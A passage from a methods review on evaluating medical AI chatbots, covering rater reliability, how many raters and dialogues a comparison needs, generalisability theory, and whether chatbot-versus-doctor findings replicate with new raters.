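The paper calls these figures "inter-rater reliability", but no two people scored the same encounter. Each resident scored an encounter immediately after taking part in it, so changing the resident changed the actor, the conversation and the rater together. The low figure for clear explanations could mean that the residents had different ideas of clarity, that the AI explained things better to one of them, or that one of them asked harder questions.

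The same three changes make the high figures more impressive, because the order of the systems stayed the same despite them. But that order was easy to reproduce, because the average scores on the case-specific rubric were far apart, at 85% for the doctors, 69% for the AI co-clinician and 35% for GPT-Realtime. The residents also knew when they were talking to a doctor, so a shared preference for human doctors could have put the doctors first in both rankings.

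The low figures are very uncertain because three systems give only three pairs per scenario. If the published figures are averages over the ten scenarios, two unrelated sets of rankings would typically give a tau-b about 0.2 away from zero, ignoring ties. Six of the 14 general items are below 0.4, so they are compatible with no agreement, and the differences between those six mean little.

Shah and colleagues recommend that future studies use several reviewers and check that actors are consistent. They could start with the encounters they have already recorded. If several new raters watched the same recordings and agreed about clarity, the low figure would more likely be due to differences between the actors or the conversations.

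The residents were probably also more alike than real patients are. Their average age was 31, eight of the ten were men, and all of them knew medical vocabulary and how to follow instructions for a physical examination. Comparing two residents who play the same patient can show that a result depends on the participant, but it will tend to underestimate how much.

### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial led from Oxford that recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine facing one or two of ten medical scenarios at home. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they were considering. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they normally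 would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Relevant condition | Right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models' replies to participants | About 69% | – |
| Participants' final answers | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and the two groups did about equally well on the level of care.

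Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the first message, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. That helps explain the fall from 95% to 69%.

The larger fall came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. The scoring made this fall look worse because it required only one correct condition and did not penalise wrong ones, which favours longer lists.

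In one pair of conversations, a single word may have changed the model's advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one of them said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is the classic warning sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but the added detail could explain it. Because the model's replies also vary by chance, finding out would require sending it each message many times. Raters could agree completely that the advice to lie down was dangerous and the advice to seek emergency care was good without learning why the replies differed.

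Each participant completed at most two scenarios, which is too few to measure one person's skill with a chatbot but may be enough to estimate how much people differ in that skill. Judging by the totals, about 1,100 participants completed two scenarios, and the data are public. If people who succeeded with one scenario were much more likely to succeed with the other, after allowing for the scenarios' difficulty, that would be evidence of lasting differences between participants.

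Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated ones played by GPT-4o. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right level of care or none did. A developer who relied on them would conclude that success depends almost entirely on the scenario, but real people given the same scenario often got different results. The simulated patients in the AMIE study may have similar problems.

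### Would newer chatbots do better?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would too. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with new participants and newer models.

Two papers from August 2026 build on the trial in other ways. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* had two raters score some of the longest conversations from the trial. When a chatbot failed to reply, one rater attributed the silence to a technical fault and the other called it hostile. This is new evidence about raters, but the participants and models are the same as in the original trial. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested newer models, but without new human participants.

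The second paper also describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a more recent product. The test suggests that how people describe their case still matters. When family or friends played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The interval is wide, but even its lower end would be a large effect.

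### People who are actually ill

Participants in the Oxford trial had their symptoms written out for them, whereas real patients have to notice and describe their own, and may not begin with what worries them most. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients of a Boston clinic talk to a newer version of AMIE before an urgent appointment. They had to exclude two other patients partway through the chat because one really wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other mental health, which were not the reasons they had given when booking. An actor playing a patient would raise a different concern like this only if the script included it.

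AMIE still did well, and its list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who then saw a clinician at the clinic. But patients who agree to such a study are not typical either. They needed a laptop or desktop computer, English as their main language and a single complaint, and they were younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Doctors who supervised the chats noticed that older people often took longer, because they typed slowly and had more medicines and past illnesses to describe.

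Patients rated these conversations less favourably than the clinicians who read them afterwards did, although most of the patients' ratings were still good. Shah and colleagues report that patients rated AMIE's empathy considerably lower than actors had, and suspect that actors are generous because they are not discussing their own health. Their explanation is plausible, but the patients and actors took part in different studies with different versions of AMIE. A fair test would have both groups use the same version and answer the same questions.

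Google has since studied real users on a much larger scale. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit users in the US described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots mostly do. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, some with standard medical questions and others with questions they chose themselves.

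The interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate, and each of the four did significantly better than the version that let users lead. So developers can control part of the variation between participants. If a chatbot asks when the headache began and how quickly it came on, less depends on whether the user thinks to mention it. But Breda and colleagues report average accuracy, which could rise because everyone did a little better or because the least forthcoming users caught up. Comparing the benefit of an interview for people who wrote short first messages and people who wrote long ones would give some idea of which happened.

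Among the Fitbit users, the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the clinician's diagnosis, as reported by the user, 77.7% of the time. Among 1,509 people from a general US survey panel, the figure was 72.6%. Both figures depend on people reporting their diagnoses correctly, and only 1,228 of the Fitbit users reported one.

The 77.7% is not directly comparable with the 34.5% in the Oxford trial, because it describes the chatbot's list, while the 34.5% describes what participants wrote down after reading the chatbot's replies. The closest Oxford figure to the 77.7% is the 69% of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford trial's poor results largely to incomplete or mistaken information from users, but more than half of the fall in accuracy came later, when participants passed over correct suggestions. A better interview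 would not necessarily fix that, and SymptomAI did not test whether users made better decisions.

SymptomAI's diagnoses were also better than those of clinicians who read the same transcripts. The clinicians could not ask anything themselves, so they had to rely on the chatbot's questions. They would have had a different conversation with the patient in person.

### Designs that separate the sources

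A study can separate the participant's effect from those of the scenario and the rater only if it varies each while holding the others fixed. None of these four studies does this for all three.

| Study | Participants per case | Cases per participant | Who judged each conversation or its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 1 or 2 | 3 on average | The actor |
| Bean and colleagues | About 60 per chatbot | 1 or 2 | No rater; an answer key |
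| Brodeur and colleagues | 1 | 1 | The patient and three clinicians |
| Breda and colleagues | 1 | Usually 1 | Clinicians for some, an automated judge for the rest |

With several participants per scenario, researchers can tell a difficult scenario from a participant who described it badly. Giving each participant several scenarios shows whether the same people keep having trouble or whether different scenarios trip up different people. If several raters then score each conversation, their disagreements about it no longer get mixed up with differences between conversations. A suitable model is

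score = overall average + scenario + participant + participant-by-scenario effect + rater's strictness + remainder

The participant-by-scenario effect still includes chance variation in the AI's replies, unless some participants go through the same scenario more than once. Actors can do this because they know the diagnosis from the start. Members of the public would learn it the first time. Researchers could instead resend these participants' opening messages to the AI, but this would only show how much the first reply varies.

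Real patients can't take part in the full design because each has their own illness, so the same case can't be tested with different patients. If a conversation goes badly, the illness may have been hard to diagnose or the patient may have been hard to interview. The best compromise is probably to give the same scenarios to a varied group of ordinary people, measure how much they differ, and then check whether the same problems appear with real patients.

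## How many raters and conversations does a comparison need?

The number of raters a study needs depends on what the scores are for. Finding the conversations that went badly takes several raters per conversation. Comparing two systems takes fewer, as the diabetes study showed, but too few can still make the comparison unreliable.

### Averaging several raters

The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how much averaging improves reliability. If a single rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of n raters' scores has reliability

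ρₙ = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In the diabetes study, the ICC for one clinician was 0.272. For three clinicians, the formula gives (3 × 0.272) / (1 + 2 × 0.272), or 0.53. Solving for n gives the number of raters that a target reliability t requires:

n = [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − ρ) / ρ]

For a target of 0.80, the first part is 4, so the diabetes study would need 4 × 0.728 / 0.272 = 10.7, rounded up to 11 clinicians per answer. Jafari and colleagues found an ICC of 0.087 for the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries, which would require 42 psychiatrists by the same calculation.

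The estimate of 42 psychiatrists is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ICC gives a range of 29 to 75. Most of the 42 would be needed only to average out differences in strictness. If the same psychiatrists scored every answer and only the ranking mattered, the relevant figure would be ICC(3,1), probably about 0.27, and 11 psychiatrists would be enough.

The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the existing ones. Textbooks usually set a stricter requirement, that the parts of a test be "parallel", meaning that they measure the same thing equally well. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, prove that random sampling from a large pool is enough for long tests, even if the questions measure different things. In their simulations of short tests that measured several things, however, the formula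 could overestimate reliability. Raters take the place of questions here, so a projection from three psychiatrists with different outlooks may be too high.

Sometimes a researcher can't recruit more raters. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents rating their own child's aggressiveness. A researcher can train more students to rate the child, but she can't recruit more parents. Similarly, when participants score their own conversations, no second rater has had the same experience of the conversation. Even when many raters are available, averaging more of their scores does not remove a bias they share.

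### Comparing two systems

Suppose R raters each score N pairs of dialogues, and in each pair two chatbots, A and B, deal with the same problem. Subtracting chatbot B's score from chatbot A's leaves one difference score per rater and pair. The subtraction removes each rater's general strictness, but three kinds of variation remain:

- V(raters): some raters favour chatbot A more than others do, perhaps because they like long answers.
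- V(items): chatbot A has a bigger lead on some problems than on others.
- V(rest): raters react differently to particular dialogues, and they are sometimes inconsistent.

If every rater scores every pair, the variance of the average difference is

V(raters)/R + V(items)/N + V(rest)/(N × R)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. For example, with invented values of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.50 for the three components, three raters and 100 dialogues per chatbot give a variance of 0.04/3 + 0.25/100 + 0.50/300 = 0.0175 and a standard error of 0.132 points.

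| Raters | Dialogues per chatbot | Difference scores | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.079 |
| 7 | 43 | 301 | 0.115 |

Having the three raters score ten times as many dialogues barely helps, because the rater term, V(raters)/R, stays at 0.0133 however many dialogues they score. Using four times as many raters helps much more and takes less than half as much work as adding the dialogues.

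The last row uses the same amount of work as the first but divides it better. For a fixed number of difference scores B, the best number of raters is

R = √[B × V(raters) / V(items)]

which is 6.9 when B is 300. Seven raters who score 43 pairs each are about as precise as three raters could be with an unlimited supply of dialogues.

Small panels also widen the margin of error because they give a poor estimate of V(raters). Researchers usually double the standard error to get the margin, but with three raters the right multiplier in this example is about 3.4. The margin is then 0.45 points with three raters and 100 dialogues, compared with 0.16 with twelve raters.

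V(raters) can be large. The AI audiologist's average lead was more than three times as large with one rater as with another, although part of that gap may be due to the raters scoring different consultations.

Crowdsourcing can nearly eliminate this term. If 300 people each scored a different pair, the variance would be (0.04 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 300 and the standard error would be 0.051. This is the most precise way to collect 300 difference scores if people are easy to recruit, but few studies could recruit and train 300 clinicians to score one pair each. Researchers also could not tell from these scores how much of the variation came from the raters and how much from the dialogues.

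### Generalisability theory

The formula for two chatbots is a simple case of generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. The theory treats each score as a sum of effects from everything the design varies, such as raters, tasks and occasions, and from their combinations. A generalisability study (G study) estimates how much variance each of these contributes, and a decision study (D study) uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be.

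Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied both steps to 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. Two human examiners and seven AI models marked every text. The human marks were more reliable overall, but combining them with the AI marks improved reliability. Song and colleagues treated raters and tasks as "random", meaning that those in the study were a sample of a larger possible set.

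Treating raters as "fixed" limits the conclusion to the people who took part, for example whether these three raters preferred chatbot A. To conclude that other people like them would prefer it too, the analysis has to treat raters as "random". Most studies are meant to support this broader conclusion, but a standard test on the panel's average scores treats raters as fixed.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how much the results can depend on whether raters are treated as fixed or random. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5. The task is much simpler than a conversation, but the fully crossed design makes the sources of variance easy to separate. Of the 28 differences between pairs of models, 19 were statistically significant when raters were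 treated as fixed, but none were when raters were treated as random.

The three raters disagreed about the models more than the models' averages differed. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another's scores did not clearly depend on the number of emojis. Leaving out one rater changed the winning model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku could finish anywhere from first to last. A test with only three random raters can detect little except large and consistent differences, so this does not prove that the models are equally good.

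Sadab and Sakhawat then ran a D study, which uses a coefficient for how reliably the design ranks the models:

G = V(models) / [V(models) + V(models × raters)/R + V(models × sentences)/N + V(rest)/(N × R)]

The study reports a G of 0.336 for three raters and 290 sentences. According to its calculations, reaching 0.80 would require 27 raters, and no number of sentences would be enough with only three. The claim about sentences is correct, because V(models × raters) shrinks only when the number of raters grows.

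But 27 is probably too low. The variance between the eight models' averages was about 0.012, and V(models × raters) was about 0.068. Using 0.012 as V(models) in the formula gives roughly the published G, so Sadab and Sakhawat seem to have treated all the variance between the averages as real differences between the models. Disagreement among three raters would by itself produce a variance of about 0.068 / 3, or 0.023, which is more than they observed. The usual estimate of V(models) is therefore zero, and these data are not enough to determine how many raters a reliable ranking would take.

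### Dividing a fixed budget

These formulas apply to average scores. For other measures, such as how often an automated judge matches the majority of people, researchers have used simulations.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated people and two AI models that rate the same items, such as the toxicity of comments. The models are therefore automated judges, not chatbots whose answers people score. The simulation works as follows:

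1. Fit a statistical model to real ratings, so that each simulated item has its own average and spread.
2. Draw K human ratings for each of N items.
3. Draw K ratings per item for model A from the same distributions, so that A imitates people perfectly.
4. Do the same for model B, but first shift each item's average up or down by a random amount.
5. Calculate how well a significance test detects that A is closer to the people than B is.

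Model A is designed to be better, so a study that fails to detect its lead has too few ratings. Homan and colleagues tried this with seven datasets and found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few. When they limited the shift to 0.1 and measured the average distance from the human ratings, the test needed 2,000 ratings in total for one set of toxic comments and 100,000 for tweets about Brexit, both with 100 ratings per item. For a set of hateful comments, 4,000 ratings in total were enough, with 10 per item.

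Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" and asked how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. They tried 1 to 500 ratings per item and concluded that the smallest workable budgets almost always had more than 10. But the answer depended heavily on the measure, such as accuracy (how often a model's most common label matches people's) or total variation (how far apart the model's and people's shares of each label are).

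| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings needed | Best number per item | Total variation: ratings needed | Best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends adding items if the aim is to match the majority vote, and adding raters if the aim is to capture the range of opinion.

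### Why the measure matters

Suppose 60% of people would call an answer safe. If an automated judge is scored against the majority label, it is right when it picks "safe", whether it expects 60% or 90% of people to agree. Extra raters then help only by making the study's label more likely to match the true majority. One random rater will give the majority label 60% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven will give it 75% of the time. The researcher usually learns more by using the other ten ratings on ten new answers.

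Measures that compare the whole distribution of ratings need more raters because a single rating per answer can favour the less accurate judge. Suppose 60% of people would call an answer safe, and judge A predicts 60% while judge B predicts 75%. If the study draws one human label and one label from each judge, A's label will differ from the human one 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but B's will differ only 45% of the time (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75). B therefore looks better, and adding more answers like this one would make that mistake look more certain. With 100 labels from each source, the observed shares would typically be within about five percentage points of the true ones, and A would usually come out ahead.

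Counting which judge is closer on each item behaves more like majority voting. Homan and colleagues explain that if judge A's error on an item is 0.10 and judge B's is 0.12, a small change in either usually leaves A the winner, so the extra precision from more raters often doesn't change the result. Adding items gives more wins and losses to count.

The numbers of ratings per item that work best for total variation would not suit most studies, however. At 80 ratings per item, 500 ratings cover only six conversations. Those six represent the rest fairly well in the simulation because model B's errors follow the same pattern throughout, but six real conversations could easily miss the topics on which a chatbot fails.

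The result also depends on how reliability is measured. Pandita and colleagues chose the figures in the table by p-value. When they instead looked for the narrowest confidence interval on the DICES data, the best number of ratings per item for total variation fell from 80 to 7.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a newer study, supports spreading ratings over more items. It tests how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel, using three collections of dialogues with emotion labels. In one collection, the first extra label reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by a further 0.221, and the gains shrank similarly in the other two. Spreading a fixed budget over many items did better than concentrating it on a few in all 15 comparisons, and significantly better in 14. This is consistent with the simulations, because the study aimed to predict opinions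 across a whole collection, not to detect a difference between two models.

### Keeping track of who gave each rating

Both sets of simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person. But in most real studies, each person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, allowed for this with a multi-level bootstrap, which makes many artificial datasets by randomly drawing both items and raters from a real one, with repeats allowed.

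For the smaller DICES set, in which everyone rated all 350 conversations, the procedure is:

1. Draw N conversations.
2. Draw K raters once, and use the same people's labels for every conversation. These labels are the human standard.
3. Keep the conversations but draw a new group of K raters. Their labels stand in for model A.
4. Make model B in the same way as A, then replace a fixed fraction of its labels with random ones.
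5. Calculate how much closer A is to the human standard than B is.
6. Mix A's and B's labels at random and repeat the calculation, to see what differences would arise if the two models were equally good.
7. Repeat everything 1,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of differences from the mixed labels that exceed those from the unmixed ones.

For comparison, Pandita and colleagues ran a version that draws K raters separately for each conversation. An unusually strict rater might then affect one conversation but not the next, so differences between raters mostly average out. These differences remain when the simulation keeps the same raters throughout.

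With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, and 30% of model B's labels replaced, tracking raters in this way raised the p-value for accuracy from 0.019 to 0.045. The p-value rose because 5,000 ratings from 40 people reflect only 40 people's standards, so V(raters) in the formula for two chatbots should be divided by 40. Ignoring raters' identities amounts to dividing it by 5,000.

Both p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the conclusion would have been the same. The conclusion changed when the difference between the models was smaller, with 20% of the labels replaced. Accuracy then needed 25,000 ratings to reach significance if the simulation ignored raters' identities, and did not reach it at any budget up to 50,000 if the simulation tracked them. The average error in the shares of each label needed fewer ratings, but tracking raters still raised the number from 1,000 to 2,500.

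The dataset of toxic comments has a different structure, because a different small group of people rated each batch of 20 comments. Pandita and colleagues therefore drew whole batches first, then comments and raters within each batch. With 30% of labels replaced, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and three other measures, and from 500 to 1,000 for three more.

The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true requirement was between 250 and 500 before the change and between 1,000 and 2,500 after it, so the increase could be from twofold to tenfold. Part of the increase may come from similarities between comments in the same batch.

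### What the simulated "worse model" assumes

In all of these simulations, model B is a copy of the better model with random errors added. Real chatbots seldom differ this way. One may be warmer and the other more accurate, and raters may disagree about which matters more, as the oncologists and cancer patients seem to have done. Random errors do not cause this kind of disagreement, so the simulations probably understate how many raters are needed to compare such chatbots.

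They may also understate the number of conversations needed. If a chatbot is excellent except when a user takes blood thinners, finding that flaw requires enough conversations about blood thinners. Random errors, by contrast, occur throughout, so even a handful of conversations will contain some.

Replacing 30% of the labels also makes model B much worse, whereas two leading chatbots may be nearly equal. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyses studies in which people choose the better of two answers. The margin on a prompt is how far people's preference is from an even split. The evidence grows with the number of judgements multiplied by the average squared margin, so if the margins are half as large, a study needs four times as many judgements.

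By a standard calculation, a study needs about 200 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one chatbot 60% of the time. It needs about 1,200 if the true figure is 54% and 4,900 if it is 52%. Judgements by the same few raters are not independent, so these numbers are minimums.

Pandita and colleagues acknowledge in *Forest vs Tree* that they did not simulate other kinds of error or check their predictions by collecting new ratings, which their laboratory could not afford. Their simulations are good evidence that three to five ratings per item can be too few, but they do not establish that more than ten is right for a study of medical chatbots, in which people score the chatbots' own answers.

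### Planning a study

A researcher should first decide how large a difference between the chatbots would matter. With a reasonably large panel, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is three times its standard error. If a difference of 0.3 points on a five-point scale would matter, the standard error should be about 0.10.

The next step is a small pilot in which every rater scores every dialogue. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends this for automated judges, with the pilot varying whatever will vary in real use, and the same approach works for people. Suppose six raters score 30 pairs of dialogues. An analysis of variance on the difference scores gives three mean squares, and subtraction turns them into the variances in the formula:

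| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1.70 | (1.70 − 0.50) / 30 | 0.04 |
| Items | 2.00 | (2.00 − 0.50) / 6 | 0.25 |
| Rest | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The estimate of V(raters) is the least certain because it is based on six people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.32. A cautious researcher would repeat the calculations with V(raters) at two or three times the pilot's estimate, and would spend any spare pilot money on more raters before more dialogues.

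The pilot should use the chatbots that the main study will compare. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries differed from their mean by an average of 0.92 points for GPT-5's answers, but by no more than 0.76 for any of the other three models. Jafari and colleagues conclude that reliability estimates from one model's answers may not apply to another's. Estimating reliability separately for different kinds of item can also help. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* does this for two groups of job applicants, then projects the estimates to two and three raters.

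With the variances in hand, the researcher can list the designs that would reach the target. For a standard error of 0.10 and the values above, they are:

| Raters | Dialogues per chatbot | Difference scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | No number is enough | – |
| 5 | 175 | 875 |
| 7 | 75 | 525 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 20 | 35 | 700 |

Ten raters and 50 dialogues require the least scoring, but seven raters and 75 dialogues may cost less if each rater needs a day of training. Researchers who also want to find rare failures need more dialogues than the table requires, because 50 dialogues have only a 39% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a hundred.

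If a few participants hold all the conversations, the formula needs another term, V(participants)/P, where P is the number of participants.

When it is impractical for every rater to score every conversation, each rater should at least score both chatbots on the same problems, and raters' assignments should overlap. Without overlap, the researcher can't tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or a difficult set of conversations.

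The dataset should include codes for the rater, item and participant next to every score, which can be anonymous. With these codes, other researchers can repeat the analysis with raters as a random sample, remove one rater at a time, or run a multi-level bootstrap. Public datasets often omit these codes, as Pandita and colleagues found when looking for data to test their method, and nobody can reconstruct them from average scores.

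## Do findings hold when other raters repeat the study?

Formulas can predict how much a result would change with other raters, but they have to assume what those raters would be like. Researchers can test this directly by repeating the study, and what they test depends on what they change.

| Repetition | What stays the same | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same raters score the same items again | Raters, items and rubric | Raters are inconsistent or have changed their minds |
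| New raters score the same items | Items and rubric | The result depended on who judged |
| Raters score new items | Systems and rubric | The result depended on which questions or conversations the study used |
| Another team runs the whole study | The written method | The result depended on recruitment, or on choices nobody wrote down |

Many repetitions change several things at once. For example, the second version of the AMIE study added both raters and scenarios. Leaving out one rater at a time, as in the audiology study, takes less work than any of these repetitions but adds no new opinions.

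### The same raters four months later

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2023) had 96 raters in India and the US judge 990 chatbot conversations. They repeated the study four months later with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part in the first round. In each round, about 40 people rated each conversation, answering 24 safety questions and one about whether the conversation made sense. The two rounds had 173 raters in total. The larger DICES set has the same number of raters and conversations, so these are probably the same ratings.

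Eleven of the 19 returning raters contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Aroyo and colleagues find this concerning, but they don't report how many questions each person answered twice. There were 990 conversations with 25 questions each, so the maximum is 24,750. The average rater judged about 412 conversations per round. If these were assigned at random, a typical returning rater would have seen about 170 of them again and answered roughly 4,300 questions twice, in which case ten contradictions would be very good consistency.

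The 3,199 contradictions make up at least 13% of that rater's repeated answers. Judging by the published distances between raters, two people gave different answers to only about 7% of the safety questions. This rater therefore disagreed with their own earlier answers more often than two random raters disagreed with each other. They may have misunderstood the task in one round or rushed through it.

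The returning raters were also an unusual group. Fourteen came from a recruitment pool that had only 25 people in the first round, and five from a pool of 71. A better study would ask a random sample of raters to return, and would measure each rater's disagreement with themselves and with other raters in the same unit. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) measures both for translations as the average absolute difference between two scores.

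For around a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 of the 40 on each side. If 25 raters consider a conversation safe and 15 consider it unsafe, a random panel of three of them would go against the majority 31% of the time, and two such panels would disagree about 43% of the time. Repeating the study with three raters per conversation could therefore change many labels even if opinion in the whole pool stayed the same.

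Most raters in the second round were new, so comparing the two rounds could also show how often the majority verdict changed with a panel of 40, but Aroyo and colleagues do not report this.

### New raters for the same medical answers

One of the best-known comparisons of chatbots and doctors is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the same 195 questions that physicians had answered on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

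The 95% confidence interval, 75.0% to 81.8%, is about what 585 independent judgements would give. But five of the study's co-authors made all the judgements, three for each question. They were not told who had written each answer, but ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so the difference in length may have revealed the source.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had lay people rate the answers to 65 of the same questions.

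| | Ayers and colleagues | Ruben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 5 health professionals | 1,454 US adults recruited online |
| Raters per question | 3 | About 22 |
| What each rater saw | Both answers | One answer |
| Stated author | None | Physician or chatbot, sometimes falsely |
| Empathy of ChatGPT's answers (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.25 |
| Empathy of physicians' answers (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 2.60 |

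The lay raters also found ChatGPT more empathic, so the finding did not depend on using five co-authors as raters. ChatGPT's average lead was 0.56 times the standard deviation of its lead across questions (Cohen's d = 0.56). If the leads follow a bell curve, ChatGPT was rated more empathic on about 71% of the questions.

However, ChatGPT's lead fell from 1.50 points among the health professionals to 0.65 among the lay raters. Lay people may see less difference between the answers than clinicians do. The health professionals also saw a long answer next to a short one, which may have made the short one seem colder, while the lay raters had no other answer to compare it with.

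The size of the new lead is uncertain too, because Ruben and colleagues also report averages according to what they had told the raters:

| Actual author | Raters told "physician" | Raters told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's overall average of 3.25 is below both figures in its row, and the physicians' 2.60 is above both of theirs. This is impossible if the averages and the row figures cover the same answers. One analysis may have left out some answers, or there may be an error. ChatGPT leads by about one point in this second set of figures.

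Believing that a physician had written the answer raised its empathy score by 0.35 points for ChatGPT's answers and 0.25 for physicians'. This effect is less certain than ChatGPT's lead because of how the researchers excluded people. They recruited 2,484 and dropped anyone who failed an attention check, summarised the question wrongly or misremembered the stated author. That left 978 people who had been told "physician" and 476 told "chatbot". If the two groups started out equal, the researchers kept 79% of one and 38% of the other, and the two remaining groups may have differed in how they felt about chatbots. The comparison of actual authors does not have this problem, since 721 people read ChatGPT's answers and 733 read physicians'.

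The repetition used the same answers, so it tests only the effect of changing the raters and the rating procedure. It gives no evidence about newer models, raters outside the US, or physicians writing to their own patients instead of strangers on a forum. Physicians might have done better with longer replies. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0%.

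### Other questions and other doctors

Studies with new questions have reached very different results. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease 48.4% of the time, which is compatible with an even split. ChatGPT's quality score was close to its score in the Reddit study (3.98 compared with 4.13), but the doctors' score was much higher (3.95 compared with 3.26). The two studies had different raters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ChatGPT's advantage disappeared because the doctors' answers were better.

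In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, evaluators chose the best of three answers to questions in Chinese from autistic patients. They chose the physician's answer most often (46.9% of the time), followed by ChatGPT's (34.9%) and that of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot (18.3%). Together, the two chatbots won slightly more than half of the votes.

The result reversed for advice about medicines. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of expertise preferred the physicians' answers in 97% to 100% of 70 cases. Each evaluator found factual errors in more of ChatGPT's answers (33% to 56%) than the physicians' (6% to 17%). But in *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, five volunteers without medical training favoured the chatbots, which scored 3.0 for empathy, compared with 2.1 for the urologists.

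These studies also changed the raters, the doctors and sometimes the language, so the differences in results may not be due to the questions alone. Still, the 78.6% figure comes from comparing an early ChatGPT with volunteer doctors on one forum, and having new raters judge the same answers could not have shown how much the figure depended on that setting.

### When does a repetition confirm the original?

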